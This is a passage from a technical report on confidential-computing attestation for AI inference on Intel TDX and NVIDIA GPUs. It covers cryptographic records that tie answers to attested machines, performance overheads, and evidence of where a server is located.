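A combined token can include the provider's own judgement, as the sample result from Kostal and colleagues shows. The guest part of that result comes from a virtual TPM and includes the TPM's registers 0 to 7. According to Google Cloud's list, those registers hold firmware and start-up settings, while registers 8 to 10 hold the bootloader's commands and Linux's own file measurements. The guest part also contains the verdict "azure-compliant-cvm-guestvm", which means that the VM meets a baseline that Microsoft defined. This verdict may be convenient for a customer who trusts Microsoft, but it adds no independent evidence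 for one who wants protection from Microsoft.

Google Cloud's trust domains provide two sets of measurements, one from the Intel hardware and one from a virtual TPM. To depend on Google as little as possible, a verifier should use the Intel measurements.

### A test on Google Cloud

In early 2025, the Greek security company CENSUS tested whether a customer could attest both chips on a real cloud, using early-access Google Cloud machines with fourth-generation Intel Xeons and NVIDIA H100s. Its paper, *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025), describes the work. CENSUS sent the first version to Google and Intel for comment.

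The researchers first tried to predict the measurements. They packed the kernel and start-up files of a standard Ubuntu system into one image, launched it and compared the quote with their predictions. RTMR1 matched. Google's tool reproduced the MRTD, which confirmed that the firmware was Google's. CENSUS couldn't confirm that the firmware was safe, because Google didn't publish its source code. The team didn't try to predict RTMR0, which varies more.

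They also rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from its source code and got the same hash as Intel's signed version. They found no equivalent procedure for the TDX module at the time, so they had to accept Intel's measurement of it.

Intel's composite attestation didn't work on Google Cloud because of compatibility problems. CENSUS built its own link between the two proofs:

1. The client sends a nonce to a server program in the trust domain.
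2. The server creates a key pair and a certificate, and gets a quote that contains the nonce and a hash of the certificate.
3. The client checks the quote and the measurements, and confirms that the hash matches the certificate.
4. The client opens an encrypted connection, and goes on only if the server presents the same certificate.
5. The server checks that the GPU is in confidential-computing mode and not in developer mode, attests it through NVIDIA's service, and returns the result.
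6. The client checks NVIDIA's result and uploads its work over the same connection.

The certificate prevents another machine from answering in step 5, because only the attested trust domain should hold the matching private key. This is stronger than two separate results with the same nonce. But the server chooses the GPU's nonce, so the client depends on the server program to choose a fresh nonce and to attest the GPU it actually uses. The link is sound only if the quote's measurements cover that program.

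CENSUS's findings about NVIDIA's driver make this condition harder to meet. The GPU signs hashes of its VBIOS, its fuses and the firmware that the driver loads, but not of the driver itself, which supports the cautious reading of NVIDIA's "driver" measurements. A malicious driver could therefore interfere with the encrypted session while the GPU's report stayed valid. CENSUS installed its drivers with a script when the VM first started. It advises customers to verify the driver from the processor's side, for example with a system that checks every file or disk block against a known hash.

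The other findings concern trust in Intel. CENSUS notes that Intel can derive the private key used to vouch for a machine's quotes, so Intel could sign a forged quote that passed every check. CENSUS calls this unlikely, but a government that suspected Intel might disagree. During the tests, CENSUS also found a bug in Trust Authority, which it describes as non-malicious and reported to Intel. It cites the bug as a reason for customers to compare the token with the original quote, because otherwise they are trusting the service instead of the hardware.

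Attestation and isolation generally worked as intended. The study is good evidence that an outsider could attest TDX and an H100 together in a commercial cloud in April 2025, a month before Morrison's talk. It also shows that this took custom software. By June 2026, Intel's documentation described composite attestation on customers' own servers and on "certain" clouds, so a customer still has to ask whether a particular cloud supports it.

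### Outages and updates

A combined check needs answers from both Intel's and NVIDIA's services. If each were available 99.9 per cent of the time and failed independently, both would be available for

0.999 × 0.999 ≈ 99.8 per cent of the time

That doubles the expected downtime, from about 9 hours a year to about 17.5. An outage may not affect a running job, but a VM that needs a token to get its decryption key can't start. CENSUS describes an alternative in which the VM creates its own disk key and locks it to the virtual TPM's measurements. The VM can then restart without contacting any other service, but nobody outside can revoke the key if the VM is compromised.

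Firmware updates can also lock out a legitimate VM. Google Cloud starts every new VM with the latest virtual firmware. Suppose a hospital approves one trust domain in March and writes its MRTD, M₁, into the policy that guards the key to its scans. In April, Google releases a firmware update. The first VM keeps running with its old measurement. When the hospital launches a second VM from the same disk image to handle more scans, the new firmware gives that VM a different MRTD, M₂. The second VM can't get the key because M₂ ≠ M₁, even though the processor is genuine, the firmware is Google's and the hospital's software hasn't changed.

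The hospital can avoid this by accepting any MRTD on Google's signed list, but it must then trust Google to sign only safe firmware, including versions the hospital has never examined. In Google's virtual TPM, by contrast, register 0 records a version number instead of the hash of the firmware image. Routine updates don't change that register, but it provides much weaker evidence about the firmware.

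NVIDIA's updates raise the same problem. Intel's example policy requiring driver 590.48.01 would reject the server that Asad and Grunseid tested, which ran the newer driver 595.71.05. An old driver may lack security fixes, but installing one newer than recommended can crash the VM's operating system, as happened when CENSUS installed driver 565 instead of 550.

A firmware update may be irreversible. According to NVIDIA's *Secure AI Compatibility Matrix*, a Hopper server that has moved to firmware 1.8.0 can't return to 1.7.1 or earlier. Before updating the first machine, an operator should therefore confirm that NVIDIA has published reference values for the new version and that every relying party's policy accepts them.

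Reference values can also fail without any update. In Intel's sample result, the certificates on NVIDIA's two files of reference values expire in October and December 2027. If NVIDIA didn't renew them, a strict verifier would reject a GPU that had passed the day before. Intel is also retiring its older single-GPU request format. The new format moves each GPU's findings to a different place in the token, so customers have to rewrite policies that look in the old place.

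### What common formats settle

Three standards let a programmer write one reader for several makers' evidence. SPDM, which NVIDIA's driver and GPU use, covers the messages to and from the device. The Concise Reference Integrity Manifest (CoRIM) is a common format for reference values. The Entity Attestation Token (EAT) gives common names to statements about a device, such as its model or whether debugging is off.

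The standards don't specify which parts a maker has to measure, which values are safe, or how strict a verifier should be. The same field name can also refer to different facts. Results for trust domains and GPUs both use the field "dbgstat" for debugging, but it refers to a setting the host chose for one VM in the first case and to the device in the second. "Disabled" is the safer value in both cases, but it rules out different attacks.

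The problem is greater with overall verdicts, because the same verdict can cover missing patches on one chip and unchecked components on another. The sample from Kostal and colleagues rates an out-of-date processor as "affirming". It gives the GPU the same status even though the verifier found no reference values for its fuses and some of its start-up firmware. The draft calls such items "unmatched" and distinguishes them from "mismatched" items, which contradict a reference value.

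The detailed scores also cover different properties in each part. In the sample, the trust domain has scores for identity, programs and hardware, the guest system for configuration, programs and identity, and the GPU for configuration, programs and hardware. Only programs are scored in all three. The draft's preferred method, taking the lowest of the three statuses, therefore compares statuses based on partly different properties.

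A relying party can reduce the confusion by looking up the policy behind each verdict. The draft has an optional field for policy identifiers, and the sample includes them for every part. It is safer to write requirements about the underlying facts: a minimum date for Intel's patches, debugging off in both places, and no unmatched firmware on the GPU. This takes more work and requires someone who understands both makers' documents.

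### One policy over mixed machines

*C8s* shows how one organisation can apply a single policy to machines from different makers. It builds on Kubernetes, software that spreads programs over a group of machines, and supports AMD and Intel processors with or without NVIDIA GPUs. The company Confidential.ai designed it to work on managed services from Amazon, Google and Microsoft, where the cloud company controls the scheduling software and customers can't attest it.

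Each machine sends evidence from its processor and any GPUs to a central attestation service. The service checks the evidence and issues a certificate, and machines in the group communicate only with others that have one. The service runs in a protected environment and attests to its own state, so customers can check it too. It releases the keys to model weights and other secrets only to programs that pass its checks.

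C8s also deals with AMD's lack of runtime registers. The launch measurement covers a small program that checks every container, or packaged application, before it runs. If the container's hash isn't on a signed list of approved software, the program blocks it, even if the scheduling software tries to start it. A verifier doesn't need a later measurement of each application, because the launch measurement already shows that the machine enforces the list. The same list works on Intel and AMD machines, although each kind needs its own reference values for the launch measurement.

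The benefit depends on how strictly the central service checks each type of machine, because any machine it accepts gets a certificate and can receive the same secrets as the rest. A customer with especially sensitive data might therefore exclude, for example, Hopper servers that send unencrypted data over NVLink, even if they satisfy the general policy. C8s also distrusts the hosting company's hypervisor but trusts the company not to attack the machines physically, which the processors' evidence cannot confirm.

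C8s also lets a client encrypt a request once for a pool of attested machines, any of which can decrypt it. The service can then keep running when one machine stops, and the client doesn't need to choose between Intel and AMD. But the client can't tell from the encryption alone which machine produced the answer.

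## How is a particular answer tied to the attested machine, and at what cost?

Attestation evidence covers a server's state but not the answers the server later gives. If a hospital attests a server at 9:00 and gets an answer at 9:05, the operator could have sent the prompt to a cheaper machine instead. To rule this out, the hospital needs a chain of cryptographic links from the attestation quote to the answer.

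### Linking the quote to the answer

When the confidential VM starts, a measured program inside it creates a key pair and keeps the private key in the VM's encrypted memory. It puts a hash of the public key in the quote's REPORTDATA field, so anyone who checks the quote knows that this VM presented this key.

The quote doesn't show where the key came from. If the program accepted a key pair from the host, the operator would have a copy of the private key and could sign anything with it. The verifier has to rely on the measurements to rule this out. If they match a published program that creates its own key and never exports it, only that trust domain should be able to use the key.

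The VM can use the key to set up an encrypted connection or to sign its answers. With a connection, the hospital and the VM share a secret, so the hospital knows that an answer that decrypts correctly came from the VM. This won't convince an auditor, because the hospital has the same secret and could have written the answer itself. A signature would convince the auditor, because only the VM has the private key. The connection is enough for a hospital that only wants a genuine, confidential answer, but a claim made to outsiders about finished work, like EQTY Lab's, needs signatures.

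Signing only the answer would leave out the model and the question. The VM should therefore sign a record that includes them. For example, the hospital sends a prompt x, which contains a radiologist's report and the question "Does this report mention a fracture?", along with a fresh random number n. The VM runs a serving program c with model weights w and produces the answer y, "No." If H is a hash function, the record is

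R = (H(w), H(c), H(x), H(y), n)

The VM signs R with its private key and returns the answer, the record and the signature. An auditor first checks the quote, which contains the hash of the VM's public key, then uses that key to check the signature on R. The auditor hashes the prompt and the answer and compares the results with R. Finally, the auditor compares H(w) with the hash that the model's developer published. If everything matches, the attested program reported that this model gave this answer to this prompt.

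The table shows what an operator could do if one of the links were missing.

| Missing link | What the operator could do |
|---|---|
| Hash of the public key in the quote | Create a key on an unprotected server and sign answers there |
| Measurements of the program that creates the key | Run a program that hands over the private key |
| Signature on the record | Replace "No." with "Yes." on the way back |
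| Hash of the weights | Run a smaller, cheaper model |
| Hash of the prompt | Reuse a "No." that the model gave to a different question |
| Random number n | Send last week's answer to the same prompt |

The program also has to hash the same copy of the weights that it runs. If it hashes a file on disk and then reads the file again to load the model, the host can swap the file in between. Loading the weights into protected memory first and hashing them there prevents this.

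Hashes can also reveal short answers, which matters for any record that outsiders can inspect without seeing the data. Anyone who sees H(y) can hash "Yes." and "No." and find out which one matches. The VM can prevent this by adding a secret random number to the answer before hashing it, and giving that number only to people who are allowed to check the answer.

### A private connection to the attested machine

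*OpenPcc* (2026) uses the connection method for a chat service on an Intel Xeon and an NVIDIA H100. It is inspired by Private Cloud Compute, the service behind Apple Intelligence. Apple makes the chips, certifies them and runs the servers, so its users must trust one company in all three roles. In OpenPcc, Intel and NVIDIA certify hardware that someone else operates.

The protocol works as follows:

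1. The VM creates a key pair when the serving program starts.
2. The VM requests a combined token for both chips from Intel Trust Authority and supplies its public key K. The token includes SHA-512(N ‖ K), where N is Trust Authority's nonce.
3. A gateway, which distributes requests among the machines, passes the token and K to the user's computer.
4. The user's computer checks Intel's signature, compares the token's fields with a policy, and recomputes the hash from N and K.
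5. The user's computer and the VM use a Diffie–Hellman exchange to derive the same encryption key.
6. The user's computer encrypts the prompt. The VM decrypts it, runs the model, and erases the prompt before the encrypted answer leaves.

If the gateway substitutes its own key for K, the hash in step 4 won't match. If it sends the prompt to an unattested machine, that machine can't read it because it doesn't have the private key. The gateway therefore doesn't need protection, and the prototype runs it in an ordinary VM.

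The VM creates a new key pair each time it restarts and uses it until the next restart. Anyone who stole the private key could decrypt every conversation they had recorded during that period, but not those from other periods.

The prototype's policy is lenient. It accepts a processor with the status OutOfDate, and the only trust domain measurement in its list of checks is the MRTD, which covers the virtual firmware. OpenPcc's security analysis assumes that the measurements also cover the kernel and the application. A real service would have to check the kernel and application too, and its guest software would have to confirm that the GPU is its own, since Intel collects the evidence from the two chips independently.

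OpenPcc's user can be confident about where the answer came from but gets no signed record of it to show to anyone else.

### A quote for each computation

*PAL*M* produces evidence that other people can check. The trust domain requests a new quote for each operation rather than using a separate signing key. These operations include fine-tuning a model, testing it and answering a prompt.

Someone requests an operation and supplies a challenge, usually a nonce. The trust domain loads the inputs into protected memory, hashes them, runs the operation and hashes the outputs. It then puts the operation's name, the challenge and the hashes into the quote's user data. For a single prompt, the user data includes hashes of the prompt, the model, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) and the response, along with NVIDIA's attestation token for the GPU. For a chat, PAL\*M adds a hash of the earlier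 conversation, because the reply depends on it.

This puts the answer directly under Intel's signature, so the VM holds no long-lived signing key for an intruder to steal. However, each proof needs new evidence from both chips, which took 0.7 to 1 second in the inference tests.

Training data is harder to hash because it may not fit in protected memory. If it stays on disk, the host can change it at any time, so PAL\*M hashes each record as the program reads it. Training programs usually read records in random order, and an ordinary running hash would give a different result for each order. PAL\*M therefore multiplies the hashes of the records:

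h(d₁ ‖ 1) × h(d₂ ‖ 2) × … × h(dₙ ‖ n) mod p

Here dᵢ is the record at position i, and p is a 2,048-bit prime. The order of multiplication doesn't affect the result. Each hash includes the record's position, so the product changes if the program requests record 3 and the host returns record 7.

An auditor can combine several of these proofs. If the hash of the fine-tuned model matches the hash of the model that answered a prompt, the auditor can trace the answer back to the fine-tuning data. EQTY Lab says it did something similar for MindEye 2.

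PAL\*M also checks the protocol with Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols. The proof treats the trust domain and its GPU as a single unit, so it doesn't cover an operator who substitutes evidence from a GPU in another server.

The relative overhead depends heavily on how much work one proof covers. On a server with a Xeon Silver 4514Y and an H100, answering one prompt with Llama-3.1-8B took 43.3 seconds with a proof and 14.5 seconds without. About 27 seconds of the difference was spent on hashing, mostly of the model's 15 gigabytes of weights. In a session of 50 prompts, the program needed to hash the model only once, and the total rose from 227 to 256 seconds, or 13 per cent. PAL\*M reports these overheads as 66 and 11 per cent because it divides the extra time by the longer total instead of the baseline. Both baselines ran the same work in a trust domain without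 PAL\*M's hashing, so the figures don't include the overhead of confidential computing itself.

PAL\*M can also prove a benchmark result by hashing the model, the test questions and the score. For Llama-3.1-8B on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, the proof increased the running time from 7.7 to 7.9 minutes with the questions in memory, and from 7.8 to 8.8 minutes with the questions on disk. This is good evidence that it is technically feasible to verify a benchmark result on Intel and NVIDIA chips without rerunning the benchmark, as EQTY Lab says it did.

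### EQTY Lab's record

Most of what is known about EQTY Lab's product, Verifiable Compute, comes from the company and its partners. According to EQTY Lab, a cryptographic "notary" records every data object and piece of code that an AI system uses in training and inference. The product stops the AI system if a mandatory check fails. If the system complies, the product can issue a certificate that anyone can check in a web browser.

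Hedera (2024), which runs a public ledger, describes a system in which the protected environments produce a series of attestations, EQTY Lab's tools compile these into a file called a manifest, and the manifest gets a timestamp on Hedera's ledger. The timestamp helps an auditor, who can't send a nonce to a machine as it was a year ago. Someone who discovers in October how to forge quotes can't create a ledger entry dated May. But the timestamp shows only that the manifest existed by a certain time, and the computation could have happened much earlier.

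EQTY Lab's public software kit shows more concretely what a manifest is. In the kit's *Basic Workflow*, the example program creates a signer, registers a system prompt as a dataset, and marks a function as a computation. It then runs the function with a user's prompt and exports the result in JSON, a structured text format. The kit's *API Reference* lists other things a manifest can describe, including files, models, tools and AI agents. The kit assigns cryptographic identifiers to data and links inputs to outputs through the computations that used them, so a reader can follow the whole process.

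However, the basic example contains no hardware attestation. The software creates the signer, so the signature shows only that someone with the signer's key vouched for the manifest, which could have been created on a laptop. A model can also appear in a manifest without a model signature. According to EQTY Lab's *Model Signing*, the kit attempts to sign a model only if the model is in a directory, the signer uses a particular type of key, and the programmer has turned signing on. The kit may differ from the system behind the 2025 demonstration, but it shows that an auditor should look for a quote that ties the signer's key to a protected environment.

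For the MindEye 2 demonstration, Morrison showed the manifest in Lineage Explorer, EQTY Lab's tool for viewing these records as an interactive diagram. The diagram marked the successful benchmarks in blue, and the manifest left out the details of the model and data.

Morrison put the cost at "only 10% of the compute asset". It isn't clear whether this means extra running time, extra money or a share of the hardware. Morrison also didn't give a baseline, so the comparison could be with an ordinary server or with one already using confidential computing.

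Morrison showed close-ups of the diagram as evidence of which chips ran the computation and where. None of the three sources (the talk, EQTY Lab's launch announcement and Hedera's account) explains how the record established the chips or the location. The announcement refers readers to a white paper on the product.

The obvious way to establish which chips were used is to include the Intel quote, the NVIDIA report and both certificate chains in the record. EQTY Lab's description of attestations from protected environments suggests that it did something like this, but Morrison didn't show the evidence. Neither chip's evidence contains a location, so the location must have come from somewhere else. EQTY Lab's kit lets a programmer attach names and descriptions to the items in a manifest. If someone entered "North Carolina" that way, the signature would show who made the statement but wouldn't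 make it any more likely to be true. It isn't clear from the public accounts whether EQTY Lab had stronger evidence.

### Attacks on a program that passed its check

Even a complete chain depends on the attested program continuing to behave as intended. Suppose the hospital's serving program has a bug, and an attacker sends an input too long for the memory set aside for it. The extra data overwrites the address of the program's next instruction, so the program jumps to the wrong place. Its measurements still match the published ones, and the VM keeps signing answers.

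Lindenmeier, Schwarz and colleagues (2026), most of whom work at NVIDIA, try to detect this in *WarpGuard* by checking the path a program takes while it runs. They first map all the permitted jumps in the program. During a run, their tools record the steps on the processor and the GPU, and which GPU program each call from the processor launched. A verifier then compares the recording with the map. A GPU runs thousands of threads at once, and recording each one separately would produce an enormous recording. But the GPU runs them in groups of up to 32 that normally execute the same instruction, so WarpGuard makes one entry for each group.

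Recording the launches matters because an attacker can do harm using only approved programs. In the team's example, a robot has one model that detects obstacles and another that almost always reports a clear path. Both are genuine, and each follows its own map. The verifier can detect the attack only by seeing that the processor launched the second model at a point where it should have launched the first.

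To test WarpGuard, the team reproduced a known attack in which an overflow on the GPU diverts a program from a function that adds 1 to one that adds 10. Both functions are part of the approved program, so its hash doesn't change, but WarpGuard detected the forbidden jump.

The prototype is far from a data-centre product. It runs on a Jetson Orin Nano, a small board with an Arm processor and an NVIDIA GPU. It records the processor's path but doesn't check it, and a person has to compare the launches with the rules. It also trusts the operating system and the GPU driver, which a customer renting a server would first have to check through attestation.

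It is also very slow. Across eight AI models for tasks such as recognising images, detailed recording made inference 15.5 to 120 times slower. Recording only the functions that ran reduced the slowdown to between 1.9 and 6.9 times, which would still be too great for most commercial services. The team attributes most of the slowdown to the general-purpose recording tools and suggests adding tracing hardware to future GPUs.

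The signed record would still need its hashes if WarpGuard were used. A model with altered weights usually runs the same instructions as the original, so its execution path would look normal.

### True answers and complete records

In the earlier example, the hospital's record would still be valid if the model had missed a fracture mentioned in the radiologist's report, because the signature covers only what the model wrote. A valid record for MindEye 2 could show which model reconstructed an image from a brain scan, but not whether the person had seen that image. The hash of the scan identifies a file, but someone still has to vouch that the file came from the right patient.

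An operator can also mislead with valid records by leaving some out. For example, they could run a benchmark ten times with different random settings, keep the best score and delete the other nine records. Every link in the remaining record would still be correct. Numbering the runs inside the protected environment would expose the gap, as long as the operator couldn't reset the counter by restarting the VM. Another safeguard would be for the operator to announce each run on a public ledger before starting it.

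The record should also cover everything that influences the answer. If the serving program adds hidden instructions before the user's prompt but the record contains only a hash of the prompt, the auditor won't know about the instructions. The same goes for documents the program looks up and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are.

### What confidential inference costs

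The record adds only part of the overhead, because the chips also have to run in confidential mode. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek, Copik and colleagues (2025) measured the slowdown from this mode on a rented H100 with an AMD processor. Llama2 7B lost between 4.4 and 7.5 per cent of its throughput (tokens produced per second), with smaller losses for longer inputs and larger batches (groups of prompts that the GPU processes together).

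Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, got much worse results with an H100 because they ran three models in turn on one GPU. Throughput was 45 to 70 per cent higher without confidential mode, so turning the mode on reduced throughput by 31 to 41 per cent. With a 40-second deadline, the server finished about half of the requests in time in confidential mode and 70 per cent without it.

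The most detailed measurements for Blackwell come from Asad and Grunseid, who used the same server, disks and GPUs for each pair of runs and changed only the protections. They work at Confidential.ai, the company behind C8s, so they have an interest in showing that the overhead is low, but they also published the configurations that performed badly.

| Study | GPUs | Model and load | Baseline | Cost |
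|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrapek and colleagues | One H100 | Llama2 7B, various batch and input sizes | Ordinary H100 VM in the same cloud | 4.4–7.5% of throughput |
| *OpenPcc* | One H100 | Llama-3 8B, batches of up to 64, 128-token answers | Same server and gateway, protections off | Median 6.7% longer wait for the first token; 3.8% lower throughput afterwards |
| Martínez Ibarra and colleagues | One H100 | Three models of 7–8 billion parameters, taking turns | Confidential mode off | 31–41% of throughput |
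| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen3-8B, 16–64 requests at once, standard software | Same server, protections off | 34–39% of throughput |
| Asad and Grunseid | One B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, 1–32 requests at once, modified software | Same server, protections off | Under 1% |
| Asad and Grunseid | Eight B200s | MiniMax-M2.7 (229 billion parameters), 32 requests at once, 2,048-token answers | Same server, protections off | About 3% of throughput |

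The GPU does arithmetic at full speed in confidential mode, so nearly all the cost comes from communication. Each time the processor launches a piece of work on a B200, the encrypted command takes 15.7 microseconds instead of 3.45. In one test, Qwen3.5-9B answered eight prompts at once and needed about 185 launches for each step of output:

185 × (15.7 − 3.45) microseconds ≈ 2.3 milliseconds

That matches Asad and Grunseid's measurements, in which each step went from 4.5 to 6.8 milliseconds and throughput fell by a third. The remedy is to record a sequence of launches once and submit it to the GPU as a single unit, called a CUDA graph. In a simple test program, confidential mode made each step 2.41 times as long without a graph and 1.04 times as long with one.

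Most of the slowdown with Qwen3-8B comes from waiting. Normally the GPU starts the next step while the previous token is still being copied back to the processor. In confidential mode, standard software waits for the encrypted copy to finish, leaving the GPU idle. Asad and Grunseid moved the copying to a separate thread, which cut the time per token on one GPU from 8.68 milliseconds to 5.63, the same as without confidential mode. A customer who sees a 35 per cent slowdown may therefore gain more from updating the serving software than from replacing the hardware.

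When a model runs on several GPUs, encrypting the NVLink traffic slows the exchange of partial results by about 10 per cent. The GPUs exchange the most data while they read the prompt, so the overhead is a smaller share of the total time when the answer is long. For MiniMax-M2.7 on eight GPUs, the overhead was 14.4 per cent with 256-token answers but only a few per cent with 2,048-token answers. Using four GPUs instead of eight reduced it to 1.5 per cent and kept 94 per cent of the throughput.

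Loading a model is slow because all its weights have to cross the encrypted link between processor and GPU. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 gigabytes a second in one test and 3.5 in another, compared with 51.6 without confidential mode. A service that keeps one model on the GPU only has to load it once, but the three models that took turns on the H100 had this delay at every switch.

Asad and Grunseid didn't measure attestation. In OpenPcc, getting a combined token took 2.03 seconds, and the user's computer needed another 1.53 milliseconds to check it. If N requests share one token, the average cost per request in milliseconds is

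2,032/N + 1.53

The attestation delay is about 2 seconds for a single request, 22 milliseconds for each of 100 requests, and 3.6 milliseconds for each of 1,000. Encrypting a prompt takes only microseconds. A busy service can therefore attest every few minutes with little effect on speed, but someone who sends one short prompt will notice the delay.

The choice of baseline can change the measured overhead as much as the hardware does. When Chrapek and colleagues ran Llama2 on Xeons without a GPU, TDX added 5.5 to 10.7 per cent overhead compared with running directly on the machine, but only 3 to 7 per cent compared with an ordinary VM. EQTY Lab's 10 per cent figure also depends on its baseline. Suppose a job takes 100 minutes on an ordinary server and confidential mode adds 5 per cent. If EQTY Lab's figure is extra running time and includes confidential mode, the job takes 110 minutes. If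 the record adds 10 per cent to the running time in confidential mode, the job takes 115.5 minutes.

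## Can records and endorsements show where the machine is?

An Intel quote and an NVIDIA report would look the same whether the server stood in a guarded data centre or in someone's garage. To find out where the machine is, a verifier has to combine the chips' evidence with a record of its location, such as a cloud company's inventory or an inspector's report. This idea is older than confidential AI servers. *Trusted Geolocation in the Cloud*, from the US standards agency NIST, described a proof of concept in 2015.

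### Why the building affects the evidence

Some customers need to know the machine's location for legal reasons. *Mind the Gap*, an article by Flashbots, a blockchain company that runs services in trust domains, gives the example of health institutes that train a shared model on patient data and have to keep the work in one jurisdiction. Location also matters for security because it determines who can touch the hardware.

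Intel's and AMD's confidential VMs encrypt memory, which protects against someone removing the memory chips and reading them elsewhere. Rezabek and colleagues point out that both companies exclude active tampering with a running machine from their guarantees. According to SC Media, researchers showed in 2025 that someone with physical access to a server could defeat the attestation of both the processor and an NVIDIA GPU. Neither Intel nor AMD planned a fix. Intel's public response, *TEE.fail* (2025), maintains the company's position that such attacks are out of scope.

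A valid quote from an unknown building is therefore much weaker evidence than the same quote from a well-guarded one. According to *Physical integrity, attestation, and the state of permissionless TEEs*, an essay by a developer at the blockchain company Ritual, Google's data centres have armed guards, biometric checks and six layers of physical access control. A stranger would struggle to reach a server there, whereas someone who keeps a server in their own garage can work on it undisturbed.

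A list of trusted machines also limits what a forger can do. Someone who has extracted a signing key can invent the measurements in a quote, but not the platform identifier, because Intel signed it into that machine's certificate. If the verifier accepts only identifiers on a reputable company's list, it will reject quotes signed with a key from an unlisted server in someone's garage. A key copied from a listed machine would be more dangerous, because a forger could use it anywhere and the list would still show the original machine's location.

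Relying on these records requires some of the trust in cloud companies that confidential computing was meant to remove. A reader of the Ritual developer's essay asked whether it meant that protected environments don't work and everyone should just trust Google, Microsoft and Amazon. The developer replied that a large cloud company can keep the hardware out of an attacker's hands today, but conceded that a government could still compel the company to cooperate.

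In *Mind the Gap*, a short paper with the same title as the Flashbots article, Rezabek and Passerat-Palmbach argue that customers were already relying on the cloud company to keep attackers away from the machines. A record makes that assumption visible and names the company responsible. The customer then has to trust the company to guard the building and keep accurate records, but doesn't have to trust it to run honest software.

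### Google's host registry

A quote can match Google's published firmware even if the machine doesn't belong to Google, because anyone can download that firmware and run it on their own server, as the Ritual developer notes. Google now offers a further check based on the PPID, the platform identifier in the machine's Intel certificate.

Google's tutorial applies the check to a VM in us-central1-c. Google divides its cloud into regions and each region into zones, and us-central1 is its region in Iowa. The tool verifies the quote and the nonce, reads the PPID from the certificate, and looks it up in a public registry of Google's hosts. The sample record has two fields:

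| Field | Sample value |
|---|---|
| zone | us-central1 |
| timestamp | 2026-02-17T11:25:12Z |

The "zone" field contains a region here, so the record doesn't confirm that the host is in zone c. The timestamp shows when Google last provisioned the host's attestation certificates, not that anyone checked the machine's location on that date.

One host can run VMs for many customers, so Google also identifies the individual VM. It writes the VM's instance number, project number and zone in a fixed format, hashes the text, and puts the hash in the quote's MROWNER field. For the sample VM:

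MROWNER = SHA-384(instance 987654321098765, project 123456789012, zone us-central1-c)

The verifier computes the same hash and compares the two. The hashes would differ if the quote came from another customer's VM, or if Google had started this VM in us-central1-b. The tutorial's tool gets the three values from a Google service that the VM can query. A distant verifier should already know which values to expect. Otherwise, an operator could supply the details of whichever VM produced the quote.

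Each check catches an attack that the other would miss. The host sets MROWNER, so the owner of a garage server could copy the sample's hash into it, but that server's PPID wouldn't be in Google's registry. A verifier that checked only the registry would accept a quote from any VM on a Google host, including one that the attacker had rented. If both checks pass, the verifier knows that Google lists this host in us-central1 and that the host labelled this VM as in zone c.

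Google is the source of both facts, since Intel doesn't know where the machine is. This is good evidence if a Google customer is making the claim, because Google has little reason to lie about one customer's job, but it offers no protection against Google itself.

The sample record also has no signature. Someone who downloads it directly from Google can be confident of its source, but an auditor who finds a saved copy a year later can't tell whether somebody edited it. The auditor can look up the PPID again, but will get Google's current record, which may have changed since the job ran.

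Flashbots has already added the check to its own verification software, since the check needs only one web request. The company would prefer a method that every hosting provider could use.

### Intel's ownership endorsements

Intel has designed such a method, called the Platform Ownership Endorsement (POE). Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026) define its format in *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, a draft that expires in January 2027. An endorsement is a small signed file that links a machine's PIID, the other platform identifier in Intel's evidence, to the name of the machine's owner. If the PIID in the file matches the one in the machine's evidence, the verifier adds the owner's name to its findings.

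The draft's sample names the owner as "csp.example". Bronk and colleagues recommend using an internet domain name, because no two organisations share one. The file can contain only one fact about the machine, the owner's name, so it can't record a city, a state or a data centre. A company that wants to endorse anything else must publish its own format.

The signer of an endorsement, whom the draft calls the issuer, may be the owner or another company acting for the owner, but is not Intel. Anyone can create a signing key and issue a file stating that their own server belongs to a famous cloud company. The relying party therefore has to decide in advance which issuers to believe, and about which owners. The draft tells verifiers to pass on the owner's name unchanged and recommends that they also report who signed, so that the relying party can spot a mismatch.

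The issuer needs its own way of knowing which machines the owner has. In the design Flashbots describes, the cloud company records the permanent number in each processor it buys. When a server first starts, it generates its PIID, and Intel signs a manifest that links the PIID to the processors inside. The company issues an endorsement only if those processors are in its records. If maintenance later gives the server a new PIID, the company can repeat the check and issue a new endorsement.

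Every endorsement has a start and end date. Intel's tool sets a five-year lifetime by default, and the draft's sample runs from 2 June 2026 to 2 June 2031. Bronk and colleagues advise issuers to choose shorter periods and suggest renewing endorsements whenever Intel runs a TCB recovery, the process that follows a newly disclosed flaw.

The end date matters because the format has no way to revoke a single endorsement. The issuer can revoke its signing certificate, but that cancels every endorsement signed under it, so the draft suggests a separate certificate for each fleet, customer or batch. The owner can also reset the server to its factory state, which gives it a new PIID that the old endorsement no longer matches. That works well for an honest company selling old servers, but a dishonest owner can skip the reset.

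The Ritual developer considers POE the most important near-term development because it would put smaller hosting companies such as OVH on the same footing as Google. The essay attributed slow adoption to Intel's unfinished tools. By July 2026, Intel had published one program that creates and signs endorsements and another that checks them.

### Data Center Execution Assurance

A machine with a valid endorsement can still run altered host software. Rezabek and colleagues, mostly at Flashbots, designed Data Center Execution Assurance (DCEA) to check the host's software as well as its owner. DCEA uses the server's physical TPM, the security chip that virtual TPMs imitate. Each chip has its own key, and DCEA assumes the cloud company has certified this key as belonging to a machine in one of its data centres.

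The design guards against an operator who combines evidence from two machines, as in the earlier example of a quote and a GPU report from different servers. For example, the operator might run a hospital's trust domain on a server in a garage and rent another server from a reputable cloud company. When the hospital asks for evidence, the operator sends the garage server's quote with a signed statement from the cloud server's TPM. Both are genuine, but together they make it look as if the trust domain is in the cloud company's building.

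DCEA's stronger version is for "bare-metal" rentals, where the cloud company supplies a whole server and someone else installs the host software. It has four steps:

1. As the server starts, an Intel feature called Trusted Execution Technology measures the hypervisor and the program that provides a virtual TPM. It records the results in two registers of the physical TPM.
2. The virtual TPM creates a signing key that works only while those registers contain the approved values.
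3. The trust domain puts a hash of the virtual TPM's public key in its quote. The physical TPM signs a hash of the same key.
4. The verifier sends a nonce and checks both chains of certificates. It confirms that the hash in the quote matches the key that signed the virtual TPM's statement, and compares the trust domain's measurements with the virtual TPM's.

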